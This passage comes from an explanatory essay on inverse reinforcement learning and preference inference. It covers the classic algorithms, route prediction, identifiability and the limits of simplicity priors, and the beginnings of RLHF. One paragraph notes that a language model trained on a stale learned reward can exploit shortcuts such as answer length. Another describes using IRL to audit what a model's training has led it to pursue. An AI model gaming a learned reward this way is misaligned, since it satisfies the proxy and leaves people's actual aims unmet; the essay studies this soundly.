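The sums run over all states, and the rewards must stay within fixed bounds. This is a linear programme, a standard kind of optimisation problem that a computer can solve quickly. If the bounds are −1 and 1 and λ is small, the solution assigns a reward of 1 to the café and −1 to home. These values would mean that the person loves the café and hates home as much as the bounds permit, although the observer saw only that the person never stayed in.

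This version needs the expert's complete policy. Ng and Russell also gave one that works from a sample of behaviour, and The Gradient's *Learning from humans* notes that having only a sample is more common with human data. But the sample still has to come from an optimal policy. If the person stays at home one day in ten, both choices can be optimal only if their rewards are equal, so the observer has to conclude that the person has no preference between them.

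### Matching feature counts

*Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) starts from the difficulty of writing a reward function for driving. Abbeel and Ng wrote that they could drive competently but did not believe they could confidently specify a formula for "driving well". They aimed only to perform as well as the expert, rather than to find the expert's true rewards, so they did not have to assume that the expert is optimal.

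Their method describes each state by a list of features, φ(s), such as whether the car has just hit something or is in the middle lane. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of these features, R(s) = w · φ(s), with unknown weights w. A policy, π, then has feature expectations:

μ(π) = E[Σ_t γᵗ φ(s_t)]

A policy's feature expectations, μ(π), are the discounted totals of each feature that it produces on average. The policy's expected total reward is w · μ(π), where w is the vector of reward weights, so two policies with the same feature expectations earn the same reward whatever the weights are. A machine that matches the expert's feature expectations therefore performs as well as the expert, even without knowing how much the expert values each feature.

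To find a match, the algorithm:

1. starts with an arbitrary policy
2. finds the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the largest margin
3. stops if that margin is tiny
4. otherwise uses reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, adds it to the collection and goes back to step 2.

Abbeel and Ng proved that the loop ends after a limited number of rounds and that at least one policy in the collection does almost as well as the expert. A person can test the policies and pick one, or the machine can choose one at random at the start of each trip, with probabilities that bring its average features close to the expert's.

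A random mix of policies can match an expert's feature averages without behaving like the expert. If speed is a feature, a driver who always does 60 km/h has the same average as a machine that does 40 on half its trips and 80 on the rest. The two are equally good under a reward that is linear in speed, but few passengers would consider them so. Many mixtures can match the same averages, and the method has no principle for choosing among them.

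### A distribution over rewards

Ramachandran and Amir objected to looking for one reward function at all, because a typical set of demonstrations contains too little information to single one out. They calculated a probability for each candidate instead:

P(R | O) ∝ exp(α Σ_i Q\*(s_i, a_i, R)) × P(R)

O is the list of observed states and actions, and Q\* is the total reward the expert could expect after each action, given R. The parameter α corresponds to β in Boltzmann rationality and allows for mistakes by the expert. P(R) is the prior. This is the same Bayesian calculation as in inverse planning, but with the expert's beliefs assumed to be true.

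For a journey, the prior might favour low rewards for most states and high rewards for a few destinations. In an adventure game, a locked door doesn't matter once the player has the treasure, so Ramachandran and Amir used a prior in which similar states tend to have similar rewards. They also showed that their method's most probable reward under one particular prior is the same as Ng and Russell's answer, if the expert is optimal and the whole policy is known.

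A machine acting on such a distribution over reward functions can plan for the average reward, which Ramachandran and Amir proved minimises the expected loss. Suppose a machine assigns a 60% probability to Ben's rewards being 10 for anchovies and 2 for tuna, and a 40% probability to the reverse. On average, anchovies are worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8 and tuna 5.2. If sardines are worth 7 to him either way, the machine should buy sardines. A method that kept only the most probable reward function would buy anchovies.

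Listing every reward function is impossible, so the algorithm takes a random walk through them. It moves in small steps, tends to stay where the probability is high, and plans again only when a step changes which policy is best. In tests with between 10 and 1,000 states, it recovered rewards much more accurately than Ng and Russell's method. The simulated experts violated the older method's main assumption because they had either not finished learning or looked only a limited number of steps ahead.

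### Maximum entropy

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, supplied the principle that Abbeel and Ng lacked. Entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. Of all the distributions over paths that match the expert's feature counts, Ziebart and colleagues chose the one with the highest entropy, since it adds no preference that the counts don't require. It has the form:

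P(path) = exp(θ · f_path) / Z(θ)

Here f_path lists the total of each feature along the path, θ is the list of reward weights, and Z(θ) makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is the Boltzmann formula again, applied to whole paths instead of single actions.

Suppose a person has two ways to get to work and takes route A on 73% of days and route B on 27%. Dividing one probability by the other removes Z, which leaves:

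73/27 = exp(β × (R_A − R_B))

R_A − R_B = ln(73/27) / β

The logarithm of 73/27 is about 1.0. If β is 1, as in Ziebart and colleagues' formula, route A is worth about 1.0 more than route B. If β is 2, the gap is about 0.5, because a more careful chooser produces the same split from a smaller difference. Under Ng and Russell's assumption, the 27% would imply that the routes were equally good.

With many routes and features, a computer finds the weights by repeated correction. The gradient, which shows how to change each weight, is the expert's average count of each feature minus the count predicted from the current weights. In the two-route case with β at 1, if the reward gap between the routes is zero, the person should take A half the time. The person actually takes A 73% of the time, so the gap has to grow. A gap of 0.5 gives a prediction of 62%. A gap of 1.0 gives 73%, which matches the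 person's choices, so the corrections stop.

Describing options by their features lets the inferred reward function apply to new choices. If A takes 20 minutes, B takes 30 and nothing else about them matters, each extra minute lowers the reward by 0.1. The model then predicts that a new 25-minute route would have a reward 0.5 lower than A's, so a person choosing between those two would take the new route about 38% of the time.

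Working with whole paths also fixes a problem with models like Ramachandran and Amir's, which apply the formula to one action at a time. Ziebart and colleagues imagine three equally good paths to a destination. At the first junction, one road leads straight there and the other later divides in two. An action-by-action model gives the direct path a probability of 50% and the other two 25% each. Maximum entropy gives each path a third, because all three have the same reward.

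People may not behave like this. If the two paths that divide differ only by a side street, they are near-duplicates, like the two cans of tuna, and 50% may be the better prediction.

The original formula also applies only when each action has a definite result, and Ziebart and colleagues used an approximation for cases where results are random. A later version, maximum causal entropy, handles random results correctly. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, called it the most popular formulation of IRL at the time.

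### Drivers and a robot arm

Ziebart and colleagues tested their method on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles. The road network had over 300,000 segments, and 22 features described road types, speeds, lanes and turns. On 7,403 trips held back for testing, the predicted route shared 78.8% of its distance with the one the driver took, compared with 72.4% for a model that always predicted the fastest route. Routes predicted from preferences learned by an action-by-action model reached 77.7%, so much of the improvement would have come from learning drivers' preferences by either method.

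Google researchers later applied IRL to a road network of 200 million states, training on 110 million trips. They compared it to a formula that combined travel time and hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. For driving worldwide, IRL raised the share of routes that exactly matched the traveller's from 42.8% to 49.6%, a relative gain of about 16%. For mopeds and scooters, in a smaller set of cities, the relative gain was 24%.

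These figures measure how well a model predicts routes, which is only indirect evidence of what travellers want. The trips came from people using the app's navigation, so some of them may have been following its earlier suggestions. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* acknowledges that the model will learn some rewards that don't reflect users' real preferences, because the researchers could not remove every poor route from the data.

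IRL was long impractical on real robots because it took thousands of attempts. In *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation*, Han, Nemekhbold and colleagues (2026) taught a robot arm from scratch, in under 40 minutes, to pick up an object and put it somewhere else. The robot received recorded observations of the task, but not the actions that produced them. It learned a reward function that scored these demonstrations above its own attempts, tried to earn more reward, and updated the function as its attempts improved.

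The robot succeeded 82% of the time. Behaviour cloning succeeded 12% of the time, even though it also received the demonstrator's actions, and a reinforcement-learning method with a hand-designed reward never succeeded. The 82% comes from the best version saved during training, which Han and colleagues chose afterwards. The last version succeeded 68% of the time. On an easier task, pushing a block, the best version reached 100% but the last fell to 62%, below the 94% of behaviour cloning.

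### Language models

A language model writes by repeatedly choosing a token, which is a word or part of a word. Sun and van der Schaar describe this as a decision problem in which only the reward is missing. The state is the text so far, the action is the choice of the next token, and each action adds that token to the text. Developers can write down these transitions exactly, but they have no formula for how helpful an answer is.

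Supervised fine-tuning, the usual way to train on example answers, is a form of behaviour cloning. Sun and van der Schaar give several reasons for also learning an explicit reward. The reward can guide a model towards ways of reasoning that the examples don't contain, and it can score several draft answers so that a system shows the user only the best. People also find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write a good one. Sun and van der Schaar count methods that learn from such comparisons as IRL, though most of the field treats them separately.

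Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, learned a reward from demonstrations alone. They described every answer by eight features, including helpfulness, harmlessness, topic and length, and trained a simple classifier to distinguish the demonstrations from the model's own answers. The reward for an answer is the logarithm of the classifier's estimated probability that the answer is a demonstration. The classifier's weights show which features raise the reward. They fitted separate rewards for answers to adults and to children.

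They tested this on a small model, with 4,000 demonstrations. A judge preferred the fine-tuned model's answers to the original model's in 79.0% of comparisons, excluding ties. Further training on the learned reward raised this to 85.8%. Training directly on the helpfulness and harmlessness scores instead lowered it to 73.8%, so the demonstrations must have contained information about how to balance the features. Despite the paper's title, the demonstrations came from GPT-5.1 and the judge was another language model. The experiment therefore shows that the method can recover a language model's habits from its demonstrations.

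The classifier also needs regular retraining. As the model learns to imitate the demonstrations, the differences that the classifier used to tell them apart from the model's answers disappear, and a frozen classifier keeps rewarding features that no longer matter. The model can then learn a shortcut, such as adjusting the length of its answers.

Other researchers use IRL to teach models to reason where no program can check the answer. In *Escaping the Verifier* (2025), a critic learns to tell a model's answers from an expert's, while the model learns to write answers that are harder to tell apart. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a reward, learned from experts' reasoning, that can also rank candidate answers and locate the step where an argument goes wrong.

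IRL can also treat the language model as the expert and infer what its training has led it to pursue. *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) calculates a distribution over the rewards that could explain a model's outputs, much as Ramachandran and Amir did for simulated experts. In *Learning from Failures*, Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025) concentrate on the pairs of outputs that an inferred reward ranks wrongly or can barely separate, since these are the most informative about what the reward has missed. Both groups tested their methods mainly on models trained to avoid toxic language, where researchers already know roughly what the objective should be. An audit would be more useful when researchers don't know the objective, but its results would also be much harder to check.

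Like inverse planning, IRL gives a machine a dedicated structure, but a reward function may also arise without one. In *Beyond Imitation*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) proved that supervised fine-tuning is a special case of a kind of IRL. A model that has only learned to imitate therefore contains an implicit reward for every token. Li and colleagues calculated these rewards from the model's probabilities and used them to improve the model further, though this doesn't mean that the model uses a reward when it writes.

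### Practical limits

All four classic algorithms require knowledge of what each action leads to. A map provides this for drivers, and it is trivial to work out for text. A robot handling objects has no such map, so Han and colleagues had it learn a model of its surroundings as it went. When they removed the model, the robot never succeeded. If a machine can't experiment or simulate, as with most medical treatment records, it can't find out what would have happened had the expert acted differently.

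Planning takes the most computation in IRL because most algorithms solve a complete reinforcement-learning problem each time they adjust the reward. Training Google's worldwide model took the equivalent of one graphics processor running for 1.4 years. The researchers saved time by assuming that people weigh up many possibilities for the next 10 steps and then follow the best route. Training was 70% faster than with maximum entropy, and the predictions were slightly better, perhaps because real drivers plan in a similar way.

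*rePIRL* (2026) points out that language models have too many possible states for exact planning. Recent methods therefore improve the policy a little, adjust the reward a little, and repeat. This takes less computation but can be unstable, because the reward changes each time the policy gets closer to maximizing it. The falling success rates in the block-pushing task are an example of this instability.

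The choice of features can also distort the result. Suppose that route B takes 10 minutes longer than A and also goes over a hill. Each extra minute lowers the person's reward by 0.04 and the hill lowers it by 0.6, so the total gap is still 1.0. If the designer recorded only travel times, the model will fit a penalty of 0.1 per minute. It will then predict that, given a choice between A and a flat route 10 minutes longer, the person takes the longer route 27% of the time, when the true figure is 40%. More data about the same two routes wouldn't correct this.

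Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) met a related difficulty in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, when they replaced road features with values. They gave each value its own reward and tried to learn how much weight a simulated traveller put on each. The weights were harder to learn because the values were correlated, so a route that served one often served another.

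Neural networks can learn combinations of features that nobody chose by hand, but they can't use information that wasn't recorded. Google's researchers partly avoided this problem by also giving each road segment its own adjustable reward. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a road as private because it has a gate, but the gate is always open, and the model learned from drivers that the road was usable. In nine test cities, the network and the segment rewards together raised the accuracy of maximum entropy IRL from 45.2% to 50.1%.

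A reward learned for one street in Nottingham can't be used in Cairo. Google trained a separate model for each region, and each did worse in the others. The researchers suggest that local preferences may explain this. A learned reward can also fail in a new place where people want the same things, because it may reward a means to what they want rather than the thing itself. If motorways are always the fastest roads in one city, a preference for speed and a preference for motorways explain its drivers' choices equally well. A model that learns the preference for motorways will recommend slow routes in a city where the motorways are jammed.

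One remedy is to watch people in several environments. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review, describes a proof that the learned reward will transfer if the effects of actions differ enough between environments, even if more than one reward function fits the data. A week of driving data from each of several cities may therefore be more useful than a year of data from one.

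## Why behaviour alone does not settle what a person wants

Data from several cities helps because drivers' behaviour in one city fits more than one reward function. This is a problem of identifiability, meaning that even unlimited data of this kind would not single out one answer. It arises even if the observer knows exactly how people turn what they want into what they do. An observer who doesn't know this has far more explanations to choose from. One who assumes something false about it, which researchers call misspecification, may confidently settle on a wrong explanation.

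### Different rewards, same behaviour

Some differences between reward functions are harmless. Adding 100 to every reward, or doubling every reward, leaves a person's ranking of all possible policies unchanged. A machine that inferred one such function instead of another would still make the right choices.

Other differences are harmless only while conditions stay the same. Suppose a woman leaving work gets a reward of 2 for walking straight home, or a reward of 3 for stopping at a café and then 0 for walking home from it. Her discount factor is 0.9, so the café route is worth 3 + 0.9 × 0 = 3, and she prefers it. Now add 90 to the reward for going to the café and subtract 100 from the reward for walking home from it. The café route is worth 93 − 0.9 × 100 = 3, as before. The new reward function describes someone who loves the café and hates leaving it, but the woman would behave the same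 way.

This is an example of potential shaping:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The function Φ gives each state a number, here 100 for the café and 0 for everywhere else. Whatever a person gains by entering a state, they lose by leaving it. Since Φ can be any function, infinitely many reward functions fit the same behaviour. This remains true however rich the data is, according to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026).

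A second ambiguity arises when an action has an uncertain result. Suppose a man takes a bus that is late half the time. He may value a punctual journey at 10 and a late one at −6, or both at 2, or a punctual one at −6 and a late one at 10. The average is 2 in each case, and only the average affects whether he takes the bus.

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proved that these are the only two ambiguities if people are Boltzmann-rational and the observer knows their β, their discount factor and the effects of their actions. In that case, every reward function that fits their behaviour ranks all policies correctly, as long as the machine uses it in the same environment with the same discount factor. An observer who assumes that people always choose the best option learns less. If Ben takes tuna every time, this observer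 can't tell whether he would prefer anchovies or sardines when the tuna runs out. If Ben were Boltzmann-rational, he would occasionally take the other cans, and how often he took each would reveal his ranking.

The ambiguities become harmful when something changes. If a machine plans the woman's walk with a discount factor of 0.95, the second reward function makes the café route worth 93 − 95 = −2, so the machine sends her straight home, even though the café is still better under her true rewards. If the bus becomes punctual, its value to the man is 10, 2 or −6, depending on which of the three explanations of his choice is right. Skalse and Abate proved that if the effects of even one action change, the reward functions that fitted the old behaviour can differ as much as possible in how they rank policies.

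*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives an extreme case, in which the reward for each action is the logarithm of how often the person takes it. If a student revises on 99% of evenings before an exam, her reward is ln 0.99 (about −0.01) for revising and ln 0.01 (about −4.6) for doing anything else. This reward fits her behaviour perfectly, but it treats revising as something she wants for its own sake, so it predicts that she would carry on revising if the exam were cancelled.

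Many methods could ignore such problems because they used the learned reward only where all the candidate rewards lead to the same behaviour. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) reports that the problems appeared when researchers moved a learned reward to a new environment. Some researchers have since tried to narrow the candidates by using demonstrations from several environments, under several discount factors or from several experts.

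Economists often infer rewards from behaviour by adding an assumption, such as that one action has a known reward in every state. If they also know the person's discount factor and beliefs, they can calculate all the other rewards. But if the assumed rewards are wrong, the model can fit the observed behaviour perfectly and still make wrong predictions about new conditions.

The ambiguity is larger when the observer doesn't know a person's beliefs. With ten states and three actions, a policy contains 20 independent numbers. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* counts 321 in the discount factor, rewards and beliefs behind it. Information about the goal can help, as it did with Lunar Lander. The review describes a study in which economists worked out what professional tennis players believe about how their serves affect their chances of winning a game. They could do this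 because they assumed that servers want to win and restricted the form the beliefs could take.

### A person of unknown rationality

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), Mindermann and Armstrong asked what an observer can learn about a person's preferences without knowing how rational that person is. They described the person as a pair consisting of a reward function, R, and a planner, p. The planner is the process, rational or not, that turns the reward function into a policy, so it contains all the person's biases. The observer knows the policy perfectly and has to find the pair that produced it.

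Suppose Ben takes tuna whenever a shop has both tuna and anchovies. At least three pairs explain this:

| Planner | Reward for tuna | Reward for anchovies | What Ben takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: takes the option with the highest reward | 1 | 0 | Tuna |
| Anti-rational: takes the option with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | Tuna |
| Indifferent: takes tuna whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | Tuna |

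A helpful machine would buy Ben tuna if it accepted the first explanation and anchovies if it accepted the second. If it accepted the third, it would have no reason to buy either.

The same reversal works for any person. Let −p be the planner that treats every reward function as p would treat its negative. Then −p(−R) = p(R), so the pairs (p, R) and (−p, −R) predict the same behaviour in every environment, and watching Ben in more shops can't distinguish them. The indifferent planner produces the same policy from every reward function, so without some assumption about the planner, the observer can't rule out any reward function.

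Mindermann and Armstrong used an earlier theorem to work out how badly a machine could do in this position. Its regret is the difference between the total reward it could have earned and the reward it did earn, measured by the person's true reward function. For any policy, π, that the machine follows:

max_R Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × max_{π′, R} Reg(π′, R)

Whatever policy the machine chooses, its regret under some reward function is at least half the greatest regret possible across all policies and reward functions.

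If rewards lie between −1 and 1 and the machine buys Ben one of two cans, the greatest possible regret is 2, when it buys a can worth −1 instead of one worth 1. A machine that always buys tuna risks a regret of 2. One that tosses a coin has an expected regret of at most 1, and the theorem means that no policy could guarantee less. The paper's introduction calls the potential regret "near-maximal", which is stronger than the theorem supports. The bound also concerns the worst reward function and gives no probability that Ben has it.

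### Why simplicity doesn't help

An anti-rational Ben seems far-fetched, and scientists often deal with far-fetched explanations by preferring simpler ones. This preference is Occam's razor. Mindermann and Armstrong measured the simplicity of an explanation by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Their argument has three steps:

1. Every pair that fits contains the policy, because running the planner on the reward function produces it. No pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy itself.
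2. A program that describes the policy needs only a few extra lines to become an indifferent planner with a reward of zero everywhere. It also needs only a few to become a reward function that gives 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else, together with a planner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
3. These explanations are therefore about as simple as any explanation can be.

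Neither explanation is useful to a machine designed to help Ben, because under the first he wants nothing, and under the second he wants to do exactly what he does and never makes a mistake.

Reversing a planner and its reward function also takes only a few lines of code. Simplicity therefore gives at most a slight reason to prefer R to −R, and even that reason depends on the programming language.

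The true explanation is probably more complex than the useless ones, because it has to specify which of a person's actions are mistakes and how serious they are. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of human planning would have to include many details like this. A standard simplicity prior halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit needed to describe it. If these details took an extra 1,000 bits, the true explanation would start out 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times less probable than the useless ones. Observing more behaviour would not change this ratio, since all the explanations predict the same behaviour.

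Mindermann and Armstrong proved that the useless explanations of a person's behaviour are among the simplest, given a reasonable programming language. They only conjectured that the true explanation is more complex, and supported this with arguments about psychology. But even if the true explanation were equally simple, an observer would have no reason to choose it over the others.

Inferring what people want is still possible despite this result. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality excludes anti-rational and indifferent planners from the start. But behaviour and simplicity can't justify this assumption, so the observer has to get it from somewhere else, and it may be wrong.

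### Mistaken models of choice

People's mistakes are often systematic. On Daniel Filan's podcast, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah gave the example of someone who prefers two chocolates in 31 days to one in 30, but takes the single chocolate when day 30 arrives. Psychologists call this hyperbolic discounting. In a simple version, a reward's value is proportional to 1 / (1 + k × delay), where k is a constant.

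If a person divides the value of a reward by 1 + kt, where t is the delay in days and k is 1.5 per day, one chocolate in 30 days is worth 1/46, or 0.022, and two in 31 days are worth 2/47.5, or 0.042, so the person plans to wait for two. On day 30, one chocolate now is worth 1 and two tomorrow are worth 2/2.5, or 0.8, so the person takes the one. An observer who sees only this final choice, and who assumes that the person always chooses best with a daily discount factor of 0.99, must conclude that the second chocolate is worth at most about a hundredth of the first. A machine that accepted this conclusion would make almost no effort to get the person a second chocolate, even when waiting did no harm.

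A wrong model can also predict better than one that is nearly right. Suppose the student revises on all 60 evenings before her exam and stops on the 61st. A model in which she likes revising predicts 60 of the 61 evenings correctly. A model that correctly identifies her goal, but wrongly predicts that she will take two evenings off, gets 59 right. A method that selects models by accuracy would choose the first model, which doesn't explain why she might welcome a quicker way to prepare.

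More varied data won't necessarily expose the mistake, because a model can explain each new choice with a new preference. Shah suggested that a machine watching someone eat cake might conclude that they don't care about their health. Filan objected that people can care about their lifespan and still enjoy cake, and that the machine would also see them put on a seatbelt. Shah replied that a machine that assumed perfect rationality might then infer that people mind dying in violent accidents but not from the effects of eating cake.

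In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) studied how wrong a model of choice can be before the inferred reward becomes unreliable. They measured the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1. A distance of 0 means that the functions rank all policies in the same order, 1 means that they rank them in opposite orders, and 0.5 means roughly that they are unrelated.

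An error in β turns out to be harmless if the observer has unlimited data. In the example of the two routes to work, doubling β halved the gap between their rewards but left the better route the same. Errors in other parts of the model are more serious:

- If the observer's discount factor differs at all from the person's, the observer can't guarantee a distance below 0.5. The reason is the same as with the café. However close the two factors are, a large enough Φ turns the difference into a change of plan.
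- The same is true if the observer is wrong about what an action leads to, or if the person is.
- For Boltzmann rationality and any other model in which choices vary smoothly with rewards, arbitrarily small errors in the observed choice probabilities can reverse the whole ranking.

The last result is less alarming than it sounds. If β is 1 and Ben's reward for tuna is only 0.002 higher than for anchovies, he takes tuna 50.05% of the time. An observer who estimates 49.95% will get his preference backwards, but Ben would hardly notice. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that examples with tiny rewards aren't very worrying, but they show that setting a minimum size for rewards doesn't solve the problem, since a reward function can contain large numbers and still make almost all policies equally good.

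These are worst-case results. A single pair of reward functions is enough to break a guarantee, even if the observer would do well with most others. Few people value going to a café at 93 and leaving it at −100, and an observer who excluded such reward functions might avoid many of the errors. But the observer must not exclude the person's true reward function, which it doesn't know. Skalse and Abate also cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models of choice led to large errors in the inferred reward, and more accurate models reduced those errors. So the errors occur in practice, but improving the model can be worthwhile even though no model will be perfect.

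A machine may also need less than a complete ranking. Skalse and Abate proved that if it only has to find the best policy, the Boltzmann model works for anyone who takes every action sometimes and the best action most often. This covers people who are careless in many ways, but not someone who usually takes one chocolate now when they would be better off waiting.

### Assumptions from psychology and neuroscience

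An observer needs some assumptions about a person's rewards or planner that the observer can't learn from behaviour. Mindermann and Armstrong call these "normative assumptions". Psychology is an obvious source of them, and researchers have already built versions of inverse reinforcement learning for people who discount hyperbolically or dislike risk.

A model with the right biases can recover preferences that the Boltzmann model would miss. If it allows for hyperbolic discounting, it can explain the single chocolate without implying that the person doesn't want two. But each model covers only a few biases out of hundreds, and the size of a bias can vary between people and between products. The model must also correctly describe people's options. If the salmon has sold out and the observer doesn't know, Ben's choice of tuna will look like a decision against salmon. Freedman, Shah and Dragan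 found in 2020 that mistakes about the available options can be catastrophic.

Psychological experiments also rely on normative assumptions. An experiment can show that the digits of a social security number affect what people will pay for wine. To call this a bias, psychologists must assume that the digits have nothing to do with how much people value wine. Hardly anyone would dispute that, but other cases are less clear. In the 1970s, Slovic and Tversky asked people about the Allais paradox, a choice between gambles in which many people violate a standard principle of rational choice. People disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

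If Byrnes is right that innate circuits supply the brain's rewards, studying those circuits might give researchers more direct evidence of what people want than their choices do. But a smoker's brain may reward nicotine while the smoker sincerely wants to give up, so measuring the reward more precisely wouldn't settle whether a helpful machine should offer a cigarette.

Some researchers explain biases as efficient uses of limited thinking time in the environments where people evolved. An observer could use this explanation to work out what kind of planner to expect. Mindermann and Armstrong object that it assumes people's goals are roughly the same as evolution's, which they are certain is false.

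### Learning the biases from data

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (2019), Shah, Gundotra, Abbeel and Dragan tried to learn people's biases instead of specifying them. Their planner was a neural network that took an environment and a reward function as input and produced a policy. The method adjusted the planner and the rewards together until the planner's policy reproduced the behaviour of a simulated person.

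As Shah explained to Filan, the method needed assumptions to avoid the problem of the anti-rational planner. One was that a person uses the same planner in similar environments. This is hard to define, since a planner could consist of a separate rule for each environment and still technically be one planner. Shah and colleagues relied on the tendency of neural networks to find simple patterns. They then added one of two further assumptions:

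- The person is close to rational. Before the planner saw any behaviour from the simulated person, they trained it to produce the best policy in many simulated environments. It then had to change only as much as the behaviour required.
- The observer already knows the person's rewards in half the tasks. The planner learned the person's biases from those tasks, and the researchers then kept it fixed while inferring the rewards in the rest.

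The researchers tested the method in small grids with five kinds of simulated person. Two discounted future rewards hyperbolically, and only one of these foresaw their own impatience. Of the other three, one was overconfident that their actions would succeed, one was underconfident, and one couldn't plan far ahead. The researchers scored each inferred reward function by finding the best policy for it and measuring how much true reward that policy earned.

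Without either of the further assumptions, the policies earned about zero on average, which is what a randomly chosen reward function would achieve and what one would expect from Mindermann and Armstrong's theorem. With either assumption, the method did slightly better than one that treated people as perfectly rational or Boltzmann-rational, but only when all the methods used a neural network as the planner. The network added errors of its own, which an observer who assumed Boltzmann rationality could avoid by not using it.

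Shah expected known rewards to help much more than assuming near-rationality, since known rewards provide direct evidence about biases. On average they helped only slightly more. They were much better in two conditions and a little worse in a couple of others.

The experiment was also easier than real life in some respects. The simulated people saw their surroundings accurately, unlike Ben with his misread label, and success depended mostly on finding the square with the highest reward. Shah later said he mostly agreed that Boltzmann rationality is a reasonable model when an observer doesn't know the biases. He was fairly confident that learning a reward function from behaviour alone and then maximising it perfectly would not work.

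Known rewards are also hard to find outside a simulation. Filan suggested paying people in lottery tickets. If someone wants to win the prize, two tickets should be worth exactly twice as much as one, because they double the chance of winning. The observer can then put a number on the reward, but this relies on people treating probabilities consistently, which they often don't do.

### Asking people

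An observer could also ask people what they want. The smoker can say that he wants to quit, and the student can explain that she is revising for an exam. Shah imagined an AI system that designs a city by reading about earlier cities, surveying the future residents and regularly checking its plans with the person in charge. He expected inference from people's actions to be only a small part of its work.

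The theorem also applies to speech, because speaking is behaviour. Ben could hate tuna and have a reversed planner that makes him say he loves it. To learn from what he says, a machine has to assume that people usually try to tell the truth about what they want. That assumption is weaker than a complete theory of human bias and seems much safer. It also gives the machine a second source of evidence, whose errors may differ from those in his other behaviour. Someone who always puts off writing a paper may still be right when they say they want to finish it.

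What people say about themselves isn't fully reliable either. Mindermann and Armstrong cite evidence that the order of questions can change people's answers about their own values, and that people have blind spots about their own biases. A machine that took every statement at face value would also be using an oversimplified model of people.

### People who read each other

Mindermann and Armstrong point out that their theorem applies to human observers as well as machines, yet people constantly judge what others want and when others are making a mistake, and these judgements often agree. They conclude that people must share normative assumptions. If so, at least one workable set of assumptions may already exist.

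Agreement about what someone wants is weak evidence that the answer is right, because people can share a mistake. The onlookers in the food-truck experiments agreed about the desires of a triangle, which has none. Practical success is better evidence. Friends choose presents that people keep using, and carers learn what comforts patients who can't speak. This doesn't rule out that everyone involved is anti-rational and secretly miserable, but the same doubt applies to every human relationship.

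The success has limits, partly because some of the assumptions vary between cultures. Mindermann and Armstrong cite a 1984 study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. People have also tested their assumptions mostly on lives fairly similar to their own. Rewards that are indistinguishable in familiar conditions can lead to opposite actions in new ones. A powerful machine could create conditions that nobody has experienced, for example by redesigning a city, and assumptions that are good enough for choosing a present may not be good enough there.

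Simulation theory suggests how people might get these assumptions. Someone who uses their own mind as a model of others already has a planner with typical human biases and only has to adjust it. A machine starts without one. Its designers could build one in as a dedicated structure for understanding people, but Shah and colleagues' second approach suggests that the machine could instead learn how people plan from cases where it is told what the person wanted. The theorem therefore shows that a machine needs more than observed behaviour and a preference for simplicity, but not that it needs a dedicated structure.

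## Learning preferences from comparisons

Besides observing people's behaviour, a machine can learn their preferences by showing them two things it has done and asking which they prefer. People can make these comparisons even for tasks they can't do themselves, such as writing a sonnet or steering a six-legged robot. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fits a reward function to these judgements, then trains a model to maximise that reward.

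### Fitting a reward function to choices

Christiano, Leike and colleagues introduced RLHF in its current form in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They trained agents to control simulated robots and play Atari games without showing the agents a score. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task, watched pairs of clips lasting a second or two, and chose the better clip in each pair, typically within three to five seconds.

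A neural network called a reward model gave each step in a clip a number. To connect these numbers to the contractors' choices, Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

R₁ and R₂ are the total predicted rewards of the two clips. This is the Boltzmann formula with two options and β fixed at 1. Elo ratings in chess work similarly, since the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins.

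Training adjusts the reward model to make the contractors' actual choices as probable as possible. It does this by minimising a loss:

loss = −Σ ln P(the choice the person made)

If the model gives the first clip a total of 3 and the second a total of 2, it predicts a 73% chance that a contractor will choose the first. If the contractor chooses the first, the loss is −ln 0.73, or 0.31. If the contractor chooses the second, the loss is −ln 0.27, or 1.31, and training narrows the gap between the two totals.

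People sometimes press the wrong button even when the answer is obvious, and the formula doesn't account for this. When the gap is 10, it gives the worse clip about a 0.005% chance of being chosen, so a single slip could distort the reward model. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that contractors answer at random 10% of the time. The worse clip then has at least a 5% chance of being chosen, and no single answer can add more than 3.0 to the loss.

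### Training on the learned reward

Three processes run at the same time. The agent acts, and reinforcement learning adjusts its policy to increase the predicted reward. The system picks pairs of clips from this new behaviour and sends them to people to compare. The reward model learns from all the comparisons collected so far.

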